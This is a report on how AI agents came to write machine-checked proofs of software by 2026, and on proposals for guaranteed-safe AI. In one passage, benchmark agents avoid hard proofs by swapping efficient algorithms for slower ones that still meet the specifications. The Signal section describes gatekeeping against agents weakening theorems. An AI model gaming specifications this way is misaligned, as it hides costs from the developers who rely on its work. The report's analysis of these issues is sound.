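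Much of the work on seL4's invariants was discovering which ones the kernel needed. A benchmark built from the finished lemmas leaves that work out.

### Writing the code and the proof together

Some benchmarks give the AI only a specification and require both a program and its proof. This can be easier than proving existing code correct, since the AI can write a program that is easier to verify. In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues found that general-purpose models solved 82% of such tasks in Dafny but only 27% in Lean.

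*VERINA* (2025) consists of 189 simple, standalone tasks in Lean. By October 2026 it was so easy that it could not separate the best models. Li and colleagues found that ordinary coding agents, such as Claude Code, solved all 189 tasks with each of the four models tested. The same agents solved 69 to 71 of the 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, a harder benchmark of classical algorithms. In November, Ganguly and colleagues reported that Eureka had solved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks with a model that anyone can download, at an average of about $0.09 per task.

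Proof-writing improved just as quickly on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust. When its developers published it in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 14% of the supplied solutions correct. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them correct for $1,792, or $1.78 per problem. The researchers work at Asymptotic, a company that verifies code for customers.

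The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof in Verus, whereas Opus 5.5 worked in Lean and could revise its proofs after seeing the errors. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also tried Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The newer model and the chance to correct mistakes both seem to have helped. But the Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some in training.

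Larger programs were still difficult in August 2026. Vero contains 43 projects, each spread over several files, with 2,705 specifications in total. With 90 minutes per project, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, wrote the code and proved every specification for 27 projects. It proved 87% of all the specifications, but those it missed were often the hardest, and groups of them typically depended on the same few missing invariants. Agents also did worse on specifications that needed long chains of supporting lemmas. The seL4 benchmarks left out this work. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.5, so an agent could probably now complete more than 27 projects.

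Ye and colleagues also found five cases where an agent avoided a difficult proof by replacing an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. The simpler programs met the specifications, which didn't limit running time. A developer who measured only the cost of the proof would miss the added running time.

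### An expert's experience with Claude Code

Benchmarks don't measure how much time a person spends supervising the AI. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal verification company Galois, gives one expert's account of this supervision in 2025. The expert used Claude Code to turn a 2009 paper they had co-written on concurrent programs into definitions and proofs in Lean.

The author had already tried AI models built to prove individual Lean theorems, and found that none helped much. Besides proving theorems, the job included choosing the concepts, expressing them in Lean, breaking large theorems into lemmas and working out why a proof had failed. Claude Code could attempt all of these tasks, with the author acting as a "project manager" who assigned each stage and reviewed the result.

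The project reached 2,535 lines, including 1,232 lines of proof, and covered about half of the plan. Most requests took five to ten minutes, and Claude often needed further guidance. Occasionally it misunderstood a concept in a way that caused no error in Lean, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on them. These mistakes took so long to untangle that the author thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. The post does not give the author's total hours.

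The author trusted the proofs because Lean had checked them, but had less confidence in the definitions, which would have been "very arduous" to audit carefully. Even if proofs were easier to produce, people would still have to do much of the work on a project like this one.

### Kleppmann's forecast

On 8 December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Experts still had to guide the models at the time, but he thought the process could become fully automatic within a few years. He argued that a model's mistakes matter little here because the checker rejects them.

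Kleppmann also expected demand for proofs to grow, because he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Developers already use compiler output without reading it.

The cost forecast held up well on small programs, since within a year proofs for VeriContest cost a dollar or two each. The evidence also supports Kleppmann's view that the difficulty would move to the specification. In VeriContest's original tests, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems, acceptable specifications for 48% and valid proofs for only 14%. Five months later Serbanuta and colleagues had proofs for every problem, but they started from expert-reviewed specifications. They say they don't yet know how well the method will work on customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

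Cheaper proofs won't necessarily lead to wide adoption of formal methods because, as Kleppmann pointed out, users rather than developers bear much of the cost of bugs. He suspected that the last obstacle would be persuading people that formal methods had become practical. By October and November 2026, there was stronger evidence that they had, as AI agents began to prove whole programs correct.

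## Whole programs proved by AI in autumn 2026

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published machine-checked proofs that Claude had written about 123 open-source libraries. On 10 November Google DeepMind published proofs about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Unlike most benchmark tasks, both projects dealt with code that people already used and theorems that had no finished proof from which to take lemmas.

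### From fuzz tests to theorems

The 123 libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library, someone first writes a small entry point, which takes any string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems. In simplified form, the theorem about an entry point P is:

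for every input x shorter than 64 MB, P(x) exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines a normal exit as one with no crash, no memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of an array) and no failed assertion. An assertion is a check that stops the program if something supposedly impossible has happened. Claude proved the theorem for 239 entry points. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

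An invented example shows what such a proof involves. Suppose a program searches a text s, which has n characters, for a closing quotation mark. A backslash means that the next character is an ordinary part of the text, so the program skips it:

```
i = 0
while i != n and s[i] != '"':
    if s[i] == '\\': i = i + 2
    else: i = i + 1
```

The natural invariant is i ≤ n. Together with the loop's check that i is not n, it guarantees that s[i] lies inside the text. But if the last character is a backslash, i jumps from n − 1 to n + 1. Because i has skipped n, the loop continues and reads memory beyond the text. The proof fails here because the invariant no longer holds. Once the programmer adds a check that a character follows the backslash, the proof succeeds.

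A fuzzer would probably find this bug within seconds. Other bugs are much harder to find, and Anthropic reports that Claude found some that had gone undetected for years.

The no-crash property is far weaker than functional correctness because it doesn't depend on what the text means. A program that read the number 12 as 21 would also pass. The property is still valuable, because attackers often use memory errors to take control of a program. It is also easy to specify, because it makes sense for almost any program and the people who wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen which functions to exercise. The proof doesn't cover functions that no entry point reaches.

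### Proofs about machine code

The theorems are about compiled programs for RISC-V processors, not C source code. They rely on a model that represents the machine as a set of registers, a memory and the address of the next instruction, and defines how each instruction changes them. The model must also describe what Linux does when a program requests input or more memory. There is more to prove about a compiled program because one line of C can become several instructions, but users no longer have to trust the compiler.

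A proof about the final machine code also removes the need to trust the language's supporting code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzzing test on a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The test found a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error, in the Lean runtime, which compiled Lean programs need to run. The proof covered the zlib program but assumed the runtime was correct. A proof about the machine code would have had to cover the runtime too.

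But a proof about machine code holds only for the machine it models. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Claude's proofs, however, are for programs that use musl, a smaller C library.

The difference can matter even when the source code is identical. On Linux, C's basic character type normally runs from 0 to 255 on RISC-V and from −128 to 127 on x86. A program that uses a character as a position in a 256-entry table is then safe on RISC-V but can read from before the start of the table on x86. The RISC-V proofs are therefore good evidence about the x86 versions but don't guarantee anything about them.

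In mid-September, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 began trying to prove theorems about x86 programs directly, using frontier models guided by experts. By 30 October they had a Lean model of programs running under Linux and a proof covering one complete program with glibc, from start to exit. The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. It does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, but it limits what the program can do before such a crash.

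Much of the difficulty came from glibc. Leip reports that a simple program using it executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its main function as it would with musl on RISC-V. Some of these belong to strcmp, which compares two strings. The musl version has 14 instructions and four branches, while the version glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is optimized for speed.

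### One entry point in lines and money

The full set of proofs runs to 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). A 391-line entry point for cJSON, a library that reads a common data format, took about 630,000 lines of proof, or 1,600 for every line of code, compared with 19 for seL4.

At the seL4 team's rate of about 15,000 lines of proof per person-year, the cJSON proof would have taken 42 person-years. At the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier, it would have cost $12.6 million. No one would have paid that for 391 lines of code, and a human expert would have looked for a much shorter proof.

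Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem allows a rough estimate of the computing cost of the cJSON proof. Anthropic says the Fermat proof used about six billion output tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes. The proof has 13 million lines, so that is about 460 tokens per finished line. A line of Lean rarely needs more than a few dozen, so most of the tokens must have gone to planning, reasoning and failed attempts. At the same rate, the cJSON proof would have used 290 million tokens, which would cost about $7,300 if a million output tokens cost $25.

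COCOMO, the formula used earlier for CompCert, predicts 0.9 person-months for an ordinary 391-line program, or about $22,000. The cost ratio is then

(22,000 + 7,300) / 22,000 ≈ 1.3

The number of tokens per line is the weakest part of this estimate. Proofs about machine code are repetitive and may need much less thought per line than the proof of a famous theorem. If this number is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the ratio could range from about 1.0 to 4.3. The estimate also leaves out the text the model had to read, the people who supervised it and the work of modelling RISC-V.

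On the same assumptions, all 180 million lines would have cost about $2.1 million, less than the $3.3 million of labour in seL4's original correctness proof.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind's project dealt with a much harder property. Signal's protocol is supposed to keep messages secret even if someone steals a key. In simplified form, each phone holds a secret k, which it uses to calculate a key for the next message and then a new secret:

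message key = g(k)
new k = f(k)

The functions f and g are easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. The phone discards the old k, so a thief who copies the current one can't work out the keys to earlier messages. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. The thief could still calculate every later key, so the two phones regularly mix a fresh shared secret into k. The stolen copy is then useless for calculating new keys, a property called post-compromise security.

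A coding mistake could break either guarantee while messages kept arriving normally. Neither a proof that the code never crashes nor a proof about the protocol's design would catch it. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) therefore proved the guarantees for the machine code of libsignal, Signal's own implementation, in *AlphaProof Code*. They describe their proofs as the first to connect the security of a protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

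The work had three stages:

1. **Specification.** An AI agent, guided by people, wrote definitions and theorems in Lean.
2. **Proof.** A team of agents worked on the proofs without human guidance, using a formal model of 64-bit Arm instructions.
3. **Gatekeeping.** The system accepted a proof only if Lean's core had checked it against the approved specification.

Because of the last stage, an agent gains nothing by quietly weakening a theorem. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people do have to trust. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) adds that people reviewed every specification and that the agents ran on Google's Gemini Carbon model.

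Chaudhuri and colleagues used two standard kinds of security proof. Symbolic proofs assume that encrypted messages can be read only with the right key, and show that no sequence of moves lets an attacker learn the secret. Computational proofs represent messages as strings of bits, and typically show that anyone who could break the protocol could also break one of the cryptographic methods it uses. Neither kind can show that those methods are secure, so the guarantees depend on assuming that they are.

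To test whether the system could tell good code from bad, the researchers put two old Signal bugs back into a separate copy of the code. The agents proved that the program was insecure with each bug. This is more informative than a failed proof, which might only mean that the agents gave up too early. It also helps check the specifications, because one that was too weak might have allowed the bugs. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known. The project found no new flaws in the parts of the current code it covered.

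Those parts were narrower than some headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small program built to exercise one-to-one sessions and messaging, not the whole of libsignal. VPNLab lists what the researchers left out:

- group chats
- the Android and iOS apps
- key generation
- use on several devices
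- leaks through timing or power consumption

WhatsApp uses the same protocol but its own software, so the proofs don't apply to it.

### Human effort compared with the earlier record

The Signal project took five people four weeks, or about 0.4 person-years. The specifications and proofs for seL4's functional correctness took 11.5 person-years, or 20.5 including work on the tools. By that comparison, human effort fell by a factor of 29 to 51.

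However, seL4's proof covers everything the kernel's C code does, while DeepMind's proves ten theorems about one use of a library. seL4's integrity proof is more similar to DeepMind's, and it took 7.4 person-months, or about 0.6 person-years. DeepMind's took only a third less work than that. But the integrity proof could build on years of earlier work on the same kernel, whereas DeepMind's agents had to reason about machine code that nobody had verified.

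DeepMind's researchers also built partly on existing work, including Lean, its libraries, and proofs about Signal that people had produced without AI.

Person-years also leave out the computing that replaced the labour. At the rate assumed for cJSON, DeepMind's proofs would have cost about $75,000 to generate, less than the $120,000 for labour. The real figure may be much higher. According to VPNLab, Google called the method computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software. A full account might also include a share of the cost of training the AI model, an expense no earlier verification project had.

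Anthropic and Theorem's project lists 15 authors, which gives a rough sense of its scale. If all 15 had worked on it full-time for a year, each entry point would have taken just over three weeks of one person's time. The project used the same RISC-V model for 239 theorems, so even if the model took two person-years to build, it added less than two working days to each. A team verifying a single program would have to do all the work of building the model for that program alone. Leip makes the same distinction for x86, where the model and the proof checker only have to be built once but every program needs its own statement of what to prove.

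A single figure for how much cheaper AI has made verification would therefore be misleading. For some properties of existing code, human effort has clearly fallen more than tenfold. A clean ratio would require repeating an older project from the beginning with the same specification and recording both the labour and the computing, and nobody has done this yet.

### Why the length of a proof no longer measures its cost

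When people wrote every line, a long proof took a lot of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups whose proof in Rocq took six years and about 150,000 lines.

AI has broken this link, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, showed in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the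 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The next table shows how many person-years each proof would have taken at the seL4 team's rate of 15,000 lines a year:

| Proof | Lines | Person-years at seL4's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 6.5 million | 430 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 870 |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | 17 million | 1,130 |
| Riemann hypothesis, short version | 76,000 | 5 |
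| 239 no-crash theorems | 180 million | 12,000 |

Both versions of the Riemann hypothesis proof establish the same result, but the first was 224 times as long as the second, so the estimate falls from 1,130 person-years to 5. If someone could shorten the Signal proof as much, it would have 29,000 lines and represent about two person-years of work at seL4's rate. AI would then have reduced the human effort by a factor of five, rather than the factor of about a thousand implied by the original 6.5 million lines.

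AI-written proofs can be long for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. About 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof were generated boilerplate. An agent may also prove the same fact twice because it didn't find the first version, or spell out hundreds of cases that a person would cover with one general lemma to avoid typing them all out. Line counts also depend on the counting rules. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced "over three million lines" for a proof that has 6.5 million lines according to the technical paper.

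The Signal proof fits the square law discussed earlier. Dividing the length of the proof by the square of the number of trusted lines, both in thousands of lines, gives 6,500 / 26² ≈ 9.6, well within the range of 1.8 to 48 for the older systems. This may be a coincidence, since the trusted lines include a model of a processor and a shorter proof would give a very different figure.

A longer proof still takes more computing to check and may be harder to repair. But the better measures of cost are now tokens or dollars of computing, hours of human work, and the number of lines that someone has to read and trust.

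### Choosing and reviewing specifications

For Signal, people had to trust 26,000 lines. If a careful reader can check 50 lines an hour, reading them once would take 520 of the 800 hours that five people work in four weeks. The researchers may well have read faster, or relied on tests for the model of the processor. Even so, reviewing could easily take more human time than anything else in such a project, and faster provers wouldn't shorten the review.

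A second reader would double the cost, but there are good reasons to want one. Intel's engineers missed three bugs because their specifications were wrong, and CakeML's main theorem once relied on assumptions no machine could meet.

Signal was also an unusually good candidate because cryptographers had spent years precisely defining forward secrecy and the other properties, so the researchers knew what they wanted to prove. Most software has no such definitions. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

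Imagine an online shop whose software can refund the same order twice. It doesn't crash, and no assertion fails. To rule out the bug by proof, someone first has to write down the rule:

total refunded ≤ total paid

AI can probably suggest many such rules. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. But someone at the shop still has to decide whether the rule is right. If the shop sometimes adds a goodwill payment for a late delivery, a strict version of the rule would forbid a payment the owner wants to make. A large business program might contain thousands of these decisions, many of which nobody has ever made explicitly. For an AI system that acts in the open world, the specification would also have to define harm.

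### Modelling the environment

Zellic's theorem shows how many details a model of the environment has to settle. Leip lists several assumptions:

- the processor is the same as the one in Zellic's test system
- Linux never refuses certain requests for memory
- nothing outside the program interferes with it
- the user has not changed glibc's optional settings

The second assumption leaves out a common source of bugs. Programmers rarely test what happens when a computer runs out of memory, so the code for that case is often wrong. A stronger theorem would allow any request for memory to fail, and its proof would have to cover the program's response to each failure.

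Zellic's first model is also limited to single-threaded programs, so it avoids the interleaved operations that have kept seL4's proofs to one core. A model for an operating system kernel would need even more detail, including interrupts, address translation, attached devices and perhaps sudden loss of power. seL4's proofs rely on unproved assumptions about several of these. AI can help to write such models, and engineers can test them by running the same instructions on a real processor and comparing the results. But tests cover only some of a processor's behaviour, and attached devices may have no public specification to compare the model with.

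### Upkeep for machine-code proofs

A proof about machine code applies to one compiled program. DeepMind's proof covers libsignal version 0.105.4 as compiled by one particular compiler. A new compiler release can rearrange the instructions even if the source code hasn't changed, and the old proof no longer applies to the program people run.

If the cJSON entry point needed a completely new proof every month, the computing would cost about $88,000 a year under the earlier assumptions, four times the estimated cost of writing the code. An agent could probably reuse much of the old proof, though how much would depend on the change, as it did for seL4.

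Changes to what the software does will still need people. Extending the proofs to group chats would require people to decide, for example, which messages someone who has left a group should still be able to read. When the compiler changes, the theorem about one-to-one messages can stay the same, so agents can redo the proof without supervision.

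## Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, 2023 to 2026

The proofs about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries cover what a program does inside a computer. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also want proofs about an AI system's effects on the outside world, such as whether it could black out a city or help someone make a virus. Most of their proposals date from before AI could write long proofs, and depend on AI learning to do so.

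### Proof-carrying AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that people should run only AI systems that come with a proof of safety, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The proposal built on proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

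They wanted to extend this to physical devices. Chips would run an AI program only if it came with a valid proof, and machines that make DNA would fill an order only if it came with one. A terrorist who wanted to use AI to design and spread a virus would then have to get past the safeguards on the design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA machine and the drones used to spread the virus.

Tegmark and Omohundro considered neural networks too messy inside to verify, so they expected the AI systems in use to be ordinary code instead. A network would learn how to do a task, and another AI would then extract the method, write it as code and prove the code correct. They expected no loss of performance, because they thought a network's advantage lies in learning a method, not in running it. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which an automatic tool turned a network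 that had learned to add numbers into Python code. The researchers then used Dafny to prove the method correct for all numbers. But addition has a short, exact specification, and nobody has one for tasks such as translating a poem. The toy case also doesn't show that anyone could reduce a frontier system's abilities to code that a person or a prover could handle.

Tegmark and Omohundro called provably safe systems the only path to controllable AI. They supported the claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. They argued that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. But the theorem applies to a mathematical description of a system, and a proof may be missing only because the description omits a fact about the real system that rules out the violation.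 A proof may also exist but be far too long for anyone to find.

They divided the work into four steps: discovering a method, writing the specification, writing the code and proving it correct. In 2023 they considered the last two "really hard" and wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. AI has since made rapid progress in writing code and proofs.

### Dalrymple's plan

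David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, had published a different plan in December 2022, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Its goal was an AI system powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI without causing a disaster itself. The plan separates learning how the world works, finding out what people want, planning and acting. It rests on four hypotheses:

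- Scientists can build a model of the world that is accurate enough for this purpose and that people still understand.
- A set of conditions that people can understand is enough to rule out catastrophe.
- AI can help to prove that a plan meets those conditions in the model.
- Time limits can stop the system from entrenching itself.

Dalrymple expected any false hypothesis to be discovered before anyone used the system, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

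Kolly and Segerie described the plan in more detail in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* in April 2023, after discussions with Dalrymple. AI would draw on some two million scientific papers to write the model, and people would check it line by line. Dalrymple thought this would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie's first criticism was the plan's high "alignment tax", meaning what developers give up to make a system safe. They thought the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year.

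### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought the two lines of work together in May 2024 and defined the whole family of approaches. Its 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber coordinated the project. Under this definition, a guaranteed-safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper grades the options for each component by how much safety they would give if they worked.

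The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For each situation and action, it gives the possible results and their probabilities.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none; the assumptions are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against models made by people |
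| 3 | models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | the opinions of human judges |
| 2 | rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect |
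| 3 | handwritten formal rules for a few simple properties |
| 4 | formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | formal rules that AI wrote and people audited in full |
| 6 | handwritten formal rules for safety in a comprehensive sense |
| 7 | everything people might want, in every context |

The verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification.

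| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | no measurable guarantee |
| 1 | improvised tests |
| 2 | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | randomised tests based on templates |
| 4 | fuzzing that adapts to the system's responses |
| 5 | fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | the same search, starting where problems seem most likely |
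| 8 | the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Claude's no-crash proofs reach level 9 because they prove that the probability of a crash is zero in their model of the machine. The proofs are 180 million lines long, which rules out level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, since people only have to understand the checker. The Signal specifications roughly fit level 5. So AI has already reached high levels for some software, where the "world" is a processor and an operating system.

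### Checking a plan for a power grid

Electricity grids were among the early test cases that Dalrymple suggested, and an invented one shows how the three parts fit together. Suppose an AI system plans an island's power supply one hour at a time, including how much battery power to hold in reserve. The specification limits the probability of a shortage in any hour to one in a million. In the world model, two things can go wrong:

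- The main generator fails, which costs 40 megawatts. The probability is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 each hour.
- The wind drops, which costs 20 megawatts. The probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500 each hour.

The engineers give ranges because they don't know the exact rates. The world model is therefore a set M of possible models, and the verifier accepts a plan only if

P(shortage | plan, m) ≤ 1/1,000,000 for every model m in M

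The answer depends on how much reserve the plan includes and on whether the two failures are related:

| Reserve | Worst case if the failures are independent | Worst case if one storm could cause both |
|---|---|---|
| 25 megawatts | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 45 megawatts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 60 megawatts | no shortage | no shortage |

With 45 megawatts in reserve, the island runs short only if both failures happen in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the worst-case probability is 1/2,000 × 1/500, or 1 in 1,000,000, which just meets the specification. If a storm could cause both, the generator might fail only in hours when the wind drops, and the worst-case probability is 1 in 2,000. The AI then has to hold 60 megawatts in reserve, or the engineers have to find out how often storms cause both failures. A more cautious model is easier to defend but makes the electricity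 more expensive.

The verifier checks only the result, as with CompCert's register allocation. If it rejects a plan, a simpler backup controller can take over. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong.

A wrong model is the main weakness of the guarantee. They point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

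(1 − e)^n

Suppose the island's model is wrong in one hour out of 10,000. The formula then gives 98% for a week but only 42% for a year of 8,760 hours. The risk that the verifier allows within the model adds up to less than 1% a year, so nearly all the doubt comes from the model, and a better prover would hardly reduce it. The real grid would probably do much better than 42%, because many modelling errors wouldn't cause a shortage, but the guarantee can't be based on that. Checking a new plan every hour doesn't help unless engineers also find and correct the errors in the model.

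### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) gives the programme's budget as £59 million, with up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory. That is about $74 million, enough for roughly 250 person-years at the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier. The seL4 team had spent 31 person-years on its kernel and proofs by 2014, so ARIA can pay for about eight times as much work, but its problem is far broader.

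ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems. The programme had three parts:

- **Scaffolding:** a shared language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs.
- **Machine learning:** frontier AI that would help experts build the models and train verifiable systems.
- **Applications:** trials in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

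The second part never got beyond its preparatory phase, which gave up to five teams 3.5 months to develop full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the main phase from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple cancelled it shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon acquire many of the skills the programme was meant to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

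ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to the tools. It also widened their purpose from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other fields. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent data over dedicated wires but now send it over the internet, and the firewall would protect those connections.

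By May 2026 Ammann was running the programme. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new statement of its aims, reduced the programme to two parts, tools and applications, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA's political goal had been to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann now thought timely international agreement was less likely and wanted to make society more resilient instead.

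The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann defines success as having, by then, credible demonstrations on important systems and a toolkit that makes them possible. The statement, made nearly two years after the start, describes both as goals and reports no finished examples. As evidence that the approach can work, it cites HACMS, an older American military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

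The firewall is much more like the Signal project than like a gatekeeper for frontier AI. It would be useful, and its specification is manageable, but building it would provide little evidence about whether anyone can model the effects of a general AI system.

### Timescales

Proponents have rarely given firm dates:

| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Kolly and Segerie, from Dalrymple's roadmap | AI companies commit to the plan in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028; an international consortium starts building it by 2029 |
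| September 2023 | Tegmark and Omohundro | provably safe AI is "soon" feasible; it is unreasonable to rule out an imminent breakthrough in automated proof |
| May 2024 | Dalrymple and colleagues | a system that teaches itself to formalise and prove mathematics may be possible "in the coming years" |
| May 2026 | Ammann | demonstrations and a toolkit by the end of 2027 |

The forecasts about proof-writing have been accurate so far, with AI proving properties of widely used software three years after Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. Cooperation has fallen well short of the forecasts. The preferred date for company commitments has passed, and ARIA no longer relies on an international agreement.

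A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's account described a disagreement with Dalrymple that is the closest thing to a recorded bet. Dalrymple was more optimistic than the commenter that AI systems built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory without people for a year, at more than a tenth of normal productivity. They disagreed about how useful existing AI could be, and the commenter also doubted that anyone could prove a robot factory safe.

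### Modelling the world

Andrew Dickson published the most detailed critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, in August 2024. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, while AI systems act in a world that nobody can fully describe in symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof didn't cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

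Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a proof that a new virus is harmless might have to cover years of its effects on them. The AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and said such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

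A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proponents made. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which requires a list of sequences and a reliable way to compare them, but doesn't require simulating bodies. The reply is only partly right, because the same paper also proposes an AI that would put a limit on the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, and Dickson's objection applies in full to that proposal.

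Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The model can allow people to do anything within a broad set of possibilities, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier then checks that the plan is safe whatever they choose. This works for the island's grid, where the worst that customers can do is use a lot of electricity. It works badly for a chatbot, because hardly any useful answer is provably safe if readers might do anything with it.

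They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible if such an AI is. But people might not be able to read or audit the AI's model, and an AI could do a lot of harm with a crude plan that works one time in ten. Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions visible.

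Dickson accepted that AI would probably get better at proofs, but doubted that it would be a major help with modelling and data unless it was far beyond human level, and perhaps not even then. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute Dickson's objection. AI can now write models of processors, but manuals already describe how processors behave.

### Specifying harm

Even a perfect simulation of the world wouldn't settle which outcomes count as harm. Dickson asks, for example, whether a genuine photograph counts as misinformation if someone presents it out of context and it misleads people. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the concept of harm is vague. They add that a rule that normally matches people's judgement can fail once a powerful system looks for ways to satisfy it.

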